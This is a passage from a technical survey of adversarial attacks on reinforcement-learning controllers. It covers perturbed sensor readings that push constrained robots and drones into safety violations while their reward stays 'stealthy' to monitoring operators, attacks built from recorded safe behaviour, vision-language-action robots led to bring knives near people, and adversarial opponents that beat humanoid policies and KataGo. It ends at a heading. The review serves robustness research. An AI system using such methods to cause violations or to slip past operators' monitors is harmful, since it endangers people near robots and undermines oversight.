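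The cost of 184 is probably close to the maximum for this car. It varied by less than 1 between episodes, as it would if the car took about 16 steps to pick up speed and then stayed over the speed limit until the end. On Drone-Run, the maximum-cost attack produced a cost of exactly 79 in every 100-step episode. When both attacks reach such a ceiling, the cost doesn't show which is stronger. The cost also doesn't show how fast the car was going. Reward in the Run task mostly measures distance covered, so an 11% rise suggests that the car drove about 11% faster than usual, which probably put it only slightly over the limit.

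On three of the other tasks, another attack caused clearly more cost than the maximum-cost attack. The maximum-reward attack caused 55 more on Ant-Run and 51 more on Car-Circle, and MAD caused 18 more on Drone-Circle. A perfect maximum-cost attack would cause at least as much cost as any other attack with the same budget. When Liu and colleagues combined the two critic objectives on Car-Circle, weighting cost to reward three to one, the cost rose to 85, compared with 39 for the cost objective alone. No mixture was consistently best, and they suspect that the results depend heavily on how accurate each critic is. The cost critic may be the weaker one because a policy that almost never violates its constraint gives it few violations to learn from.

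Liu and colleagues present AMAD as a stronger version of MAD, but it caused higher cost than MAD on only three of the six tasks, and much lower cost on both drone tasks. AMAD is at a disadvantage because it perturbs observations in only about a tenth of states, while the other attacks act at every step.

Even random noise pushed the average cost over the limit on four tasks, and on both car tasks it raised it more than MAD or AMAD did. These policies would therefore exceed their limits under ordinary sensor errors of this size, even without an attacker. Directed attacks could still cause much more cost than noise, for example 11 times as much on Car-Run.

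Policies from other constrained algorithms were also vulnerable, though often less so. On Car-Run, the maximum-cost attack raised the cost to 27 for FOCOPS and 23 for CVPO, both of which had almost no violations without an attack. For SAC-Lagrangian, the cost under attack ranged from 42 to 168, depending on how much randomness its training encouraged. The 184 for PPO-Lagrangian was the highest of these costs.

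Researchers still use these attacks as baselines. In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues compared their own attack on teams of robots with random noise, MAD, maximum cost and maximum reward.

### Why a large change in action can be harmless

MAD often fails to raise cost because it ignores which way the action changes. For example, the car at its speed limit accelerates if its speed reading is too low and brakes if the reading is too high. If braking is the larger change, MAD picks the high reading and the car slows down, which is safe.

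A disturbance can ruin the robot's performance without causing a violation. A car that wanders slowly around the middle of the safe strip earns little reward but incurs no cost. On Car-Circle, MAD reduced the reward from 447 to 181, but the average cost stayed just under 5. In the videos on Liu and colleagues' project page, the car drives badly under MAD but stays between the boundaries, whereas it crosses them under AMAD and both critic attacks.

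Some episodes were severe, although the average cost was 4.9. The standard deviation was 24, as it would be if about 4% of episodes had a cost near 120 and the rest had none. An operator who looked only at the average would conclude that the policy had stayed within its limit.

An attack that minimized reward did even less to reduce safety. Liu and colleagues tried one on four of the tasks, and the cost did not rise in any of them. On Ant-Circle, the attack made the ant safer by making it worse at its task, cutting the reward from about 157 to 68 and the cost from 2.7 to 1.2. The clean figures in this separate test were somewhat lower than in the main one.

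MAD did work on the drone, with costs of 48 and 42. Liu and colleagues don't explain why. One possibility is that a flying robot needs constant correction, so a large error in any direction can carry it out of bounds, while a car under the same attack may just slow down.

The same pattern appears in a constrained problem with no spatial boundary. *Constrained Optimal Fuel Consumption of HEV* (Yan and Sun, 2024) trained a policy to control the engine of a simulated Toyota hybrid car over an 11-kilometer test drive. The reward was the negative of the fuel used, and the cost measured how far the battery's charge strayed outside its permitted range. The attacker could slightly alter the readings of battery charge and speed. MAD lowered the cost from 3.8 to 2.6, while the maximum-reward attack raised it to 10.3 and cut fuel use by about 1%, presumably by draining the battery too far. Unlike the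 robots' costs, this one depends on the size of the violation, so the increase doesn't come from counting tiny violations as full ones. The results varied a lot between runs.

### Does the reward stay up?

Liu and colleagues call an attack reward-stealthy if the victim's reward doesn't fall:

$$J_S(\nu,\pi)=V_r^{\pi\circ\nu}-V_r^\pi\ \ge 0.$$

They argue that operators can easily monitor how well a machine does its task, but may not notice a safety problem until it collides with something. If the reward drops, the operator may suspect an attack and stop the machine. If it stays the same, the violations can continue. Their abstract describes the maximum-reward attack as stealthy in this sense, but the results vary by task:

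| Task | Reward with no attack | Under maximum cost | Under maximum reward | Change under maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 625 | 625 | +11% |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 340 | 359 | +4% |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 693 | 714 | +2% |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 186 | 232 | +24% |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 248 | 296 | −34% |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 153 | 122 | −83% |

The attack was stealthy on the three Run tasks and Ant-Circle, but on Drone-Circle the reward fell from 707 to 122, an 83% drop that any operator would notice. The attack is meant to raise reward, and with an exact critic and a perfect search it couldn't lower it. The drop therefore suggests that the critic was badly wrong or the search went wrong. A lack of tempting policies can't be the reason, because Drone-Circle has them.

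The low cost on Drone-Circle is also hard to interpret. As Fan and colleagues point out, an episode's cost is the rate of violations multiplied by the number of steps, so an attack that ends the episode early can do more damage and still produce a lower total. They recommend also reporting the rate and the episode length. Liu and colleagues' tables give only total reward and total cost.

The maximum-cost attack was also nearly stealthy on the four tasks where the maximum-reward attack was stealthy. It raised the reward on Car-Run and lowered it by 2% or less on the other three. Whether an attack kept the reward up therefore depended more on the task than on which critic the attacker used. In the Run task, for example, the easiest way to violate the constraint is to go too fast, which also earns reward.

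The definition also counts any rise in reward as stealthy, however large. Liu and colleagues defend this by arguing that operators usually set a minimum for performance but no maximum, because it's hard to say what counts as suspiciously good. But on Car-Run, the attack raised the reward by 64, when the clean reward had a standard deviation of only about 1. A monitor that flagged unusually high rewards would catch that in a single episode. On Ant-Circle, the reward rose by 46 with a clean standard deviation of 29, so a single episode would often look normal.

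### Attacks that start from a written safety rule

Some designers specify safety as a logical rule instead of a cost function. Jiang, Liu and Kong built an attack that uses such a rule directly. They demonstrated it at a 2024 conference (*Demo*) and tested it more fully in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

The rules are in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what a system's measurements must do over time. In a task called PointGoal, a simulated robot has to reach a goal and avoid three circular hazards. The rule is

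$$\Phi = F(d_g<r_g)\ \wedge\ G(d_c>r_c).$$

$F$ means "at some time" and $G$ means "at all times". The robot's distance to the goal, $d_g$, must at some time be smaller than the goal's radius $r_g$, and its distance to the center of the nearest hazard, $d_c$, must always be larger than the hazard's radius $r_c$.

Each part of the rule also has a numerical score, called its robustness, which is positive if the robot satisfies that part and negative if it doesn't. For the safety part, the score is the smallest value of $d_c-r_c$ during the episode. If a hazard has a radius of 0.2, the score is 0.3 when the robot's closest distance to the hazard's center is 0.5, and −0.05 when it is 0.15. For the goal part, the score is the largest value of $r_g-d_g$. The score for the whole rule is the lower of the two.

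Jiang and colleagues trained victims to maximize the score for the whole rule, with no separate cost or threshold. The PointGoal robot reached its goal more than 95% of the time and touched a hazard less than 2% of the time.

The attacker first finds a harmful action. If it knows how the environment responds to actions, it picks the one that most lowers the safety score at the next step. Otherwise, it trains a second policy on a reversed safety rule to hit hazards. It then searches within the perturbation budget for a false observation that brings the victim's action as close as possible to the harmful one. The false readings must also show the robot making at least as much progress toward its goal as it really is, so that a monitor using the same readings detects nothing wrong.

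An attack that only lowers the victim's score is poor at causing safety violations here. The score is the lower of two parts, one for reaching the goal and one for safety. The goal part is negative until the robot reaches the goal, while the safety part is positive as long as the robot is safe. The attacker therefore just keeps the robot away from its goal. In the 2024 demonstration, the robot under this attack missed the goal but didn't touch a hazard.

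The extended study ran 500 trials per setting and measured the percentage of trials in which the victim broke its safety rule at least once. The table gives the results for the largest budget, 0.15. The white-box attacks had access to the victim's policy and to how the environment responds. The black-box attacks had access to neither and had to train a substitute for the victim. The last column gives the best result among MAD and two reward-lowering attacks, which also had to use a substitute.

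| System | White-box | Black-box | Best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal robot | 74.6% | 38.6% | 11.4% |
| CarCircle robot | 90.4% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Electric motor | 46.0% | 22.4% | 21.2% |
| Bicycle | 46.2% | 28.8% | 23.0% |

Only the last two columns give a fair comparison, because those attackers had similar access, and there the new attack had a large advantage only on PointGoal. Most of the gap between the white-box results and the older attacks comes from differences in what the attackers knew. The white-box attack also wasn't stealthy in practice. Its false readings showed good progress, but the PointGoal robot reached its goal in only 20% of trials, so anyone who checked whether it had arrived would have noticed.

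Jiang and colleagues also compared the black-box rule-based attack with the maximum-cost attack, which used a substitute critic. They attacked policies from four constrained algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian, on PointGoal and CarCircle with four budgets each. The maximum-cost attack caused violations more often in 31 of 32 comparisons. Against PPO-Lagrangian on CarCircle at the largest budget, the violation rate was 54% under the maximum-cost attack and 22% under the rule-based attack. So when the attacker couldn't see inside the victim, knowing the written rule was less useful than having an approximate cost critic.

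Reward-lowering attacks tend to be weak at causing safety violations only in tasks where a robot can fail without doing anything dangerous. In Cart-Pole, a cart has to keep a pole upright by moving left and right, so failing at the task and breaking the safety rule are nearly the same thing. With a budget of 0.03, an adversary trained to lower the victim's reward made the victim break the rule in every trial, while the black-box rule-based attack did so in 46%.

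All versions of the rule-based attack assume that the attacker knows the safety rule. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed that assumption in *Vulnerability Exploration of Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems via STL Mining*. Their method first infers the rule a policy follows, then computes perturbations to make the policy break it.

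## Attacks that use only recorded behavior, and a test on a real robot

If a manufacturer keeps its robot's policy network secret, outsiders can't compute the gradients that most of the attacks above depend on. Fan and colleagues instead built an attack from recordings of a controller behaving safely, and tested it in simulation and on a small wheeled robot. Keeping the network secret weakened the attack, in some tasks only slightly, but didn't stop it.

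### What each attacker has to know

Several years ago, researchers began looking for ways to attack a policy without access to its internals. In Behzadan and Hsu's *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019), the attacker has a replica of the victim's environment and can watch the victim's actions and rewards. The attacker trains an imitation of the victim and uses it to compute false observations that lower the victim's reward. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma's *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (2024) introduces the Behavior Imitation Attack, which steers a victim toward behavior the attacker has demonstrated.

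The table follows a comparison by Fan and colleagues. A "trial run" is any use of the victim's policy while the attacker is training or searching for a perturbation.

| Attack | Victim's gradients | Victim's critics | Trial runs of the victim | Safety rule | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | no | no | no | no | none |
| MAD | yes | no | yes | no | none |
| Maximum cost, maximum reward | yes | yes | yes | no | none |
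| Rule-based, white-box | yes | no | yes | yes | none |
| Substitute model | no | no | yes | no | none |
| Behavior Imitation Attack | no | no | yes | no | behavior the attacker wants |
| Fan and colleagues | no | no | no | no | safe behavior |

For the last two attacks, the attacker also needs an environment to practice in. For Fan and colleagues' attack, that environment must match the victim's task and supply the task reward, so the attacker must know what the robot is meant to do.

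Tamper-proof sensors would stop every attack in the table, while hiding the network would stop only some. Fan and colleagues' attacker also has to read the true observation at each step.

### From 20 safe episodes to an attack

The attacker starts with 20 recorded episodes, totaling 6,000 steps of observations and actions, with no labels for what is unsafe. It uses these recordings and its own practice to learn an estimate of the constraint, an approximation of the victim's policy, and a model of how the environment responds to actions.

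The guess at the constraint comes from comparing two sets of states. A policy that practices the task for reward, without knowing the safety limit, will go to places that the safe controller avoids. The attacker trains a network $\hat c$ to output −1 for states from the recordings and +1 for states from its own practice. With squared error and equal numbers of both, the ideal output is

$$\hat c(s)=\frac{p_{\text{practice}}(s)-p_{\text{recorded}}(s)}{p_{\text{practice}}(s)+p_{\text{recorded}}(s)},$$

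where each $p$ is how often the state occurs in that set. A state nine times as common in practice as in the recordings gets a score of 0.8. In the Run task, a speed above the limit should score close to 1, because the recordings hardly ever contain one. But the score depends only on frequency, so a harmless state that the safe controller happens to avoid gets a high score too.

The practicing policy then becomes the stand-in. It trains with PPO-Lagrangian, using the true task reward and a cost that is positive wherever $\hat c$ is positive, so it learns to respect the guessed constraint. The attacker alternates between training this policy and updating $\hat c$ for two rounds of 20 episodes each. Researchers developed this procedure, called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, so that robots could learn safety limits from examples.

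The dynamics model $f(s,a)$ predicts the next observation and needs only the recordings. During the attack, with $\hat\pi$ as the stand-in policy, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\tilde s\in B^\epsilon(s)}\ \hat c\big(f(s,\hat\pi(\tilde s))\big).$$

The stand-in chooses an action from the false observation $\tilde s$, the dynamics model predicts the result of taking that action from the true observation, and $\hat c$ scores that result. The attacker can compute the gradient through all three networks because it has access to them. It adjusts $\tilde s$ in 25 small gradient steps to increase the score, then passes the final $\tilde s$ to the real victim without testing it on the victim first.

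The perturbation can carry over from the stand-in to the victim because both have learned the same task under similar limits. For example, a falsely low speed reading will probably make any policy driving a car near its speed limit accelerate.

### Results in simulation

Fan and colleagues attacked one policy in each of five environments. Four were car and drone versions of Run and Circle, for which they used PPO-Lagrangian policies that Liu and colleagues had released. The Run cost was capped at 1 per step, so the total cost of a 300-step episode in any of these four tasks could be at most 300. The fifth environment was a map in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, where each step above 10 km/h adds a cost of 1. Each average below comes from 50 episodes.

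| Environment | Cost with no attack | Smallest budget | Cost | Largest budget | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | 0.01 | 0.003 | 7.7 | 0.007 | 11.9 |
| Car-Circle | 1.1 | 0.05 | 80.6 | 0.20 | 124.8 |
| Car-Run | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.20 | 256.6 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 0.05 | 8.7 | 0.20 | 256.1 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.2 | 0.01 | 27.2 | 0.05 | 54.8 |

The cost of 257 on Car-Run required a budget of 0.20, four times what Liu and colleagues allowed for the car. At their budget of 0.05, the attack on Car-Run produced a cost of only 1.9, within the limit of 5. On Car-Circle, however, the same budget was enough for a cost of 81.

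On MetaDrive, the reward was 247 at the largest budget and 257 without an attack, so an operator watching the reward probably wouldn't have noticed the attack. Violations were also fairly rare, with the car speeding on about 12 steps of an episode that can last 1,001. The attack on Drone-Run was less stealthy than its rising reward suggests. The reward increased from 829 to 964 as the budget grew, but the same policy earned 1,137 without an attack.

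Fan and colleagues compared their attack with random noise, the only baseline in the main comparison with equally little access to the victim. The attack caused higher cost than noise in 12 of 15 combinations of environment and budget. The exceptions were Car-Run at a budget of 0.05 and Drone-Run at budgets of 0.05 and 0.10. In seven of those 12 combinations, the attack also beat both the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks, which had access to the victim's gradients and critics. Extra information can't make an ideal attacker weaker, so those seven results probably reflect poor critics or poor searches in the two older attacks.

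Random noise is an easy baseline to beat, so Fan and colleagues also tested a simpler use of the recordings, replacing $\hat c$ with scores that measured only how unusual a state was compared with the 20 episodes. These scores require no practice states. The attack using the learned constraint caused more cost than the best of these scores in nine of 12 robot-task conditions. In the other three, it had also caused less cost than random noise.

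A separate experiment used the learned constraint with the victim's own gradients instead of the stand-in's. Comparing it with the main attack gives a fairly direct measure of what secrecy is worth. The budget is 0.10 throughout:

| Task | Random noise | Attack through the stand-in | Attack through the victim's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 |
| Car-Run | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
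| Drone-Circle | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 |
| Drone-Run | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 |

Hiding the victim's gradients from the attacker reduced the cost by 4% on Car-Circle but by 75% on Drone-Run. On Drone-Run, the attack caused twice as much cost as noise when it used the victim's gradients, but only half as much as noise when it used the stand-in. So the guessed constraint was good enough on that task, and the stand-in weakened the attack. The figures are approximate because the noise and gradient tests used 20 episodes each and the stand-in tests used 50.

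### Attacks that end the episode early

On Drone-Circle, the average cost fell from 54.8 at a budget of 0.05 to 43.2 at 0.10, even though the attacker was stronger, because more episodes ended early.

Fan and colleagues found that violations per step kept rising, from 0.092 at an attack budget of 0.01 to 0.264 at 0.20. Over the same range, the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. At 0.264 violations per step, a full 300-step episode would have 79 violations. An episode that ended after 100 steps would have 26, slightly fewer than under the attack with the smallest budget.

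A researcher who looked only at total cost could wrongly conclude that a stronger attack had made the drone safer. The same mistake could make a useless defense look effective if the defended robot crashed sooner than the undefended one.

The violation rate can also be misleading. If an attack makes a drone crash after ten steps, before the drone reaches the boundary, the rate is zero. In MetaDrive, collisions and leaving the road end the episode but add nothing to the cost, so an attack that crashed the car immediately would appear almost harmless. Researchers therefore also need to report how often episodes end early.

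### Recordings of a different policy

A manufacturer might also try to keep recordings of its controller private. To test whether that would help, Fan and colleagues attacked each victim using recordings of a different policy that had learned the same task independently. They tested 11 pairs of policies on the four robot tasks, with three budgets for each pair.

Using another policy's recordings instead of the victim's own multiplied the cost by a median of 1.03. On Car-Circle, the two costs never differed by more than 12.5. The attacker therefore needs recordings of some safe policy for the task, which might come from a public dataset or a competitor's machine.

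The attack sometimes worked better with another policy's recordings than with the victim's own. On Car-Run, the attacker failed to learn a useful constraint from two victims' own recordings, in which violations were extremely rare. When it used each victim's recordings to attack the other, the cost at a budget of 0.10 rose from 4.9 to 102 for one victim and from 0 to 130 for the other.

These tests also suggest that the main result of 12 wins in 15 was partly due to a lucky choice of victims. The attack beat random noise in only 19 of the 33 conditions when it used the victims' own recordings, and in 25 when it used another policy's recordings. Fan and colleagues didn't test recordings from a different task or from a robot with different physics.

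### A wheeled robot on an indoor track

The physical test used a ROSMASTER R2, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which drove 300-step segments of an indoor track. A fixed neural network compressed each camera image into 128 numbers, and the robot's measured speed and turning rate were added to make a 130-number observation. A PPO-Lagrangian policy, trained on the robot itself, turned this observation into throttle and steering commands.

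The attacker changed each of these encoded numbers by up to 0.1 but didn't alter the scene or the camera image. The test therefore represents an intruder in the robot's perception software, and doesn't show that someone could achieve the same effect with a sticker on the wall. Perhaps no real image would produce the numbers the attacker used.

| Condition, budget 0.1 | Segments that ended off the track | Mean cost |
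|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random noise | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| MAD through the stand-in, two versions | 10 of 25 | 30.8% and 34.7% |
| Maximum cost, using the victim's critic | 3 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Fan and colleagues, through the stand-in | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Fan and colleagues, through the victim's gradients | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

Under the main attack, the robot typically left the track after about 93 steps. Five segments with noise are too few to rule out an occasional exit, but noise caused none in nine further segments at twice the budget. The runs came from four sessions on two days, and Fan and colleagues didn't alternate between attacks. But they ended every session with an unattacked run, and the robot stayed on the track each time, so a fault that developed during a session is unlikely to explain the exits.

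Losing access to the victim's gradients weakened one version of MAD much more than Fan and colleagues' attack. The mean cost fell from 84% to 35% under MAD and from 82% to 65% under Fan and colleagues' attack, though the second drop could be due to chance with so few segments. The maximum-cost attack did poorly even with the victim's critic. The critic's predictions barely changed within the attack budget, and following its gradient mostly slowed the robot down.

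In the cost percentages, a step counts as a violation if the robot drove faster than 0.36 meters per second or turned too sharply. If the robot left the track, every remaining step also counts. This avoids rewarding an attack for ending early, but it makes exits dominate the result. A robot that leaves the track after 93 steps has a cost of at least 69% even if it never speeds.

The policy's training constraint covered only speed, while its reward penalized leaving the track. The 17 exits are therefore good evidence that the attack can make a real robot fail physically, but weaker evidence that it can make the robot violate its speed constraint.

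### Recordings of what the attacker wants

The Behavior Imitation Attack also uses recordings, but these show the behavior the attacker wants to cause. Yamabe and colleagues tested it on pairs of opposite tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. For example, the attacker had to trick a victim that had learned to open a window into closing it.

The attacker looks for an observation adversary $\nu$ that makes the victim under attack, $\pi\circ\nu$, behave as much like $\pi_{\text{tgt}}$ as possible, where $\pi_{\text{tgt}}$ is a policy that does what the attacker wants. A second network learns to distinguish recordings of $\pi_{\text{tgt}}$ from the victim's behavior under attack, and the adversary earns reward when that network classifies the victim's behavior as a recording. As with other frozen victims, ordinary reinforcement learning can train the adversary without the victim's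 gradients.

With 20 recorded episodes, the attack on the window-opening victim scored 3,962 on the closing task, compared with 4,543 for a policy trained to close windows and 947 under random noise. It scored about the same, 4,036, when the attacker saw the states but not the victim's actions. Reducing the recordings to four episodes made little difference.

A white-box attack that matched the desired action separately at each step scored only 1,666. In this test, planning over whole episodes helped the attacker more than access to the victim's gradients. The reverse task was much harder, and a victim trained to close the window scored 566 out of a possible 4,508 on opening it. Yamabe and colleagues attribute such failures to large differences between what the victim normally does and what the attacker wants it to do. They also found the attack less effective against policies that take images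 as input.

The attacker has to train with the victim running, even when the victim's actions are hidden, because it must see where its false observations lead. Someone with a copy of the robot could arrange this, but recordings alone wouldn't be enough. The experiments measured success at the attacker's task and did not include a safety cost. An attacker could presumably record dangerous behavior instead, provided it was close enough to something the victim already does.

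Adversarial training gave little protection, probably because the attacks used in training only tried to lower reward. On the window-closing test, the best attack scored 4,270 and 4,041 against two such defenses, compared with 4,505 against an undefended victim. Penalizing the policy for reacting strongly to changes in its observations lowered the score to 485. Yamabe and colleagues proved a bound on the attacker's gain that gives early steps the most weight, so they made the penalty fade over the episode. Policies trained this way were about as well protected in most tasks as those trained with a constant penalty, and earned on average 28% more reward in ordinary use.

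### Robots that act on camera images

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most attacks on these models measure whether the robot fails its task. For example, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, placed a ball with a specially computed surface pattern in view of two models and lowered their success rates by 31% to 40%. These failures, like those caused by reward-lowering attacks, are not necessarily dangerous.

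Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, measured safety violations directly, using a definition based on ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. The definition covered a dangerous tool coming too close to a person, excessive speed and forbidden collisions. Their attacker altered the camera images of two policies that control a robot arm and caused a violation in 56% of simulated trials on average.

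Keeping the victim's model secret made the attack considerably less effective. Against ACT, one of the policies, the attack succeeded 50% of the time with the victim's gradients and 10% with a substitute model's. In a physical test, an arm holding a knife approached a nearby person in four of ten trials. However, the researchers had computed the attack on recorded images and then replayed the resulting movements, so the arm, unlike Fan and colleagues' robot, wasn't responding to live images.

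An attacker can also rearrange the scene instead of altering the images. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed one hazardous object, such as a knife, where the robot was likely to touch it, then ran the model. If nothing unsafe happened, the attack moved the object closer to the robot's path and tried again up to ten times. This method requires trial runs but no access to the model's internals. Across six models, it caused the intended violation in 65% to 95.5% of simulated episodes, and in more than 80% of trials on real robot arms.

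None of the six was a safety-constrained model, so the result is only weak evidence of how well a learned constraint holds. *ShieldVLA* (2026) presents such a model and reports 57% less cumulative safety cost than SafeVLA, an earlier safety-trained model, on navigation and manipulation benchmarks.

Keeping a model's final weights secret may also give little protection if the model was built from a public one. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) computed image patches using only the public vision-language model on which the robot model OpenVLA was built. The patches cut OpenVLA's task success from 69% to 33%, while a random patch of the same size cut it to 49%. Patches computed from an unrelated public model worked no better than random ones.

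The same method barely affected a newer model, π0.5, whose success rate fell only from 97% to about 93%. Pang and colleagues suggest that its training had changed the public model too much, and that its way of generating movements smooths out disturbances. Although π0.5 resisted altered images well, it also had the 95.5% violation rate in the hazardous-object tests, where it picked up the knife.

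## Opponents that make a trained policy fail, and attempts to stop them

In a simulated wrestling match or a board game, an acting adversary is the other player, and it leaves the victim's observations accurate. Researchers have trained such opponents to beat simulated humanoids and the strongest public Go program. Most of these opponents are otherwise bad at the game. Retraining the victims has so far stopped individual opponents but has not prevented new ones from succeeding.

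### Training an opponent against a frozen victim

Because a frozen victim is in effect part of the environment, Gleave and colleagues could use standard reinforcement learning to search for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi_{\text{adv}}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_{\text{adv}}(s_t,a_{\text{adv},t},s_{t+1})\Big],\qquad a_{\text{vic},t}\sim\pi_{\text{vic}}(\cdot|s_t).$$

The attacker played many games against the victim, and after each batch the training algorithm made the actions that led to wins more likely. The attacker received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. The reward didn't depend on how the attacker played, so any behavior that won by making the victim fail earned as much as winning through skillful play.

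Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, because an optimal player of such a game is guaranteed a certain average result against any opponent. A victim that does worse than that must have a weakness. In a partly cooperative activity such as driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable, for example by a driver who is willing to crash, so a collision doesn't prove that the victim drove badly.

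The size of the weakness is called the victim's exploitability:

$$\max_{\pi_{\text{adv}}} V_{\text{adv}}(\pi_{\text{adv}},\pi_{\text{vic}})-v^*.$$

Here $V_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's average result against this victim, and $v^*$ is the best average result it could get against an optimal victim. In a game without draws, $v^*$ is a 50% win rate if the players swap sides equally often. If an attacker wins 97% of games, the victim's exploitability is therefore at least 47 percentage points. The victim may still be exploitable if an attacker fails to win, because a better attacker may exist.

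### Simulated humanoid games

Bansal and colleagues had trained the victims used in these experiments by self-play, in which each robot practiced against earlier versions of its opponent. Each robot observed the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

There were four games. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In Sumo Humans, each player tries to stay standing until the other has fallen, and Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

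The adversarial blocker in You Shall Not Pass never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of games, while a normal blocker won 47%. The adversary in Kick and Defend also won without standing up.

A player in Sumo Humans loses as soon as it falls, so the adversary couldn't win by lying down. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents won.

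Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, at most 3% of the 680 million to 1.36 billion steps used to train the victims. One training run took about eight hours on four processor cores. The whole search took more computation, since Gleave and colleagues also tried 100 combinations of training settings and reported the best of five adversaries for each victim.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victims would fail against any opponent that behaved strangely, using one opponent that moved at random and another that didn't move at all. These opponents won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, but 30% to 50% of the time in Kick and Defend. Some of the adversary's success in Kick and Defend may therefore come from the victim's general weakness against unfamiliar opponents.

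### Blinding the victim to its opponent

An opponent lying on the ground could beat a runner by getting in its way. To test for this, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the victim, replacing its readings of the opponent's joints with fixed values from a typical starting position and leaving the rest of the victim unchanged. The table gives the opponent's win rate in You Shall Not Pass.

| Opponent | Victim that observes its opponent | Masked victim |
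|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | about 1% |

The masked runner did worse against a normal blocker, as expected of a player that can't tell where its opponent is, but it beat the adversary 99% of the time. The adversary's body was as much of an obstacle as before, so physical obstruction can't explain its earlier wins. The attack stopped working because the runner no longer had information about the adversary's posture.

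The adversary therefore has much the same effect as an observation adversary, even though the victim's sensor readings are accurate. It chooses its own joint positions, which the victim observes, and the victim's network responds with actions that make the victim fall.

More information never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected performance, because the reasoner can ignore what it doesn't need. These victims hadn't learned to ignore a harmless body on the floor. But masking isn't a practical defense, because the masked runner lost most of its games against a normal blocker. An attacker could also train a new adversary against the masked runner, perhaps one that trips it.

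### Unusual activations and larger bodies

Gleave and colleagues also recorded 128 internal values, or activations, from the victim's network at each of 20,000 steps against a normal opponent, and fitted a statistical model to them. They used the model to estimate how likely the victim's activations were against other opponents. Activations were least likely against the adversary and only slightly more likely against the opponent that moved at random.

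Unusual activations can't be the whole cause of the failures, because the random opponent also produced them and almost never won in three of the four games. As with false sensor readings, a disturbance trained against the victim does far more harm than an arbitrary one. In Sumo Humans, other normal opponents produced activations as unlikely as those from the random opponent, so a monitor that looked only for unusual activations would raise false alarms there.

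Larger bodies may give the adversary more ways to disturb the victim. In Sumo Humans, 24 numbers describe the adversary's joint positions, compared with 15 in Sumo Ants, where the adversary won much less often. This agrees with research on image classifiers, which tend to be easier to fool when their inputs have more dimensions. However, the comparison covers only two kinds of robot, and four-legged robots are also harder to topple than two-legged ones.

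### A Go player that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

The humanoid victims were far from expert, so they might have failed because they lacked skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go.

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to search possible continuations, and the number of positions it explores is called the number of visits. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked was about as strong as a top-100 European player without search, and much stronger than any human with 4,096 visits per move.

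The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its internal parameters. It trained only on its own moves in games against KataGo, a method Wang and colleagues call victim-play. It also searched ahead, using its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game against the full program and learn little, so the attacker started against early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

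The first attacker trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer scoring rules that KataGo used, a few stranded enemy stones were enough to cancel the points for a large area. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones before counting, so the attack partly exploited KataGo's poor handling of the scoring rule. After Wang and colleagues added a rule to KataGo that prevented harmful passes, the attacker lost all 1,000 games it played.

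Repeating the attack against the patched program produced a different attacker, which captures large groups of stones. It also beats unpatched KataGo, as the table shows.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but slowly. At ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour on a fast home computer, KataGo still lost most of its 50 games. With so few games, its true loss rate at that setting could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

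Wang and colleagues estimated that training the attacker took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and a later estimate of KataGo's compute lowers the share to 10%. Training the attacker would still take 2,223 days (about six years) on one graphics processor. The attacker used only 600 visits per move in its search, and more search didn't help it.

Amateurs can beat this attacker, even though it beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals. This shows that the attacker wins by exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo rather than by being a more skillful player.

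### Groups that form a ring

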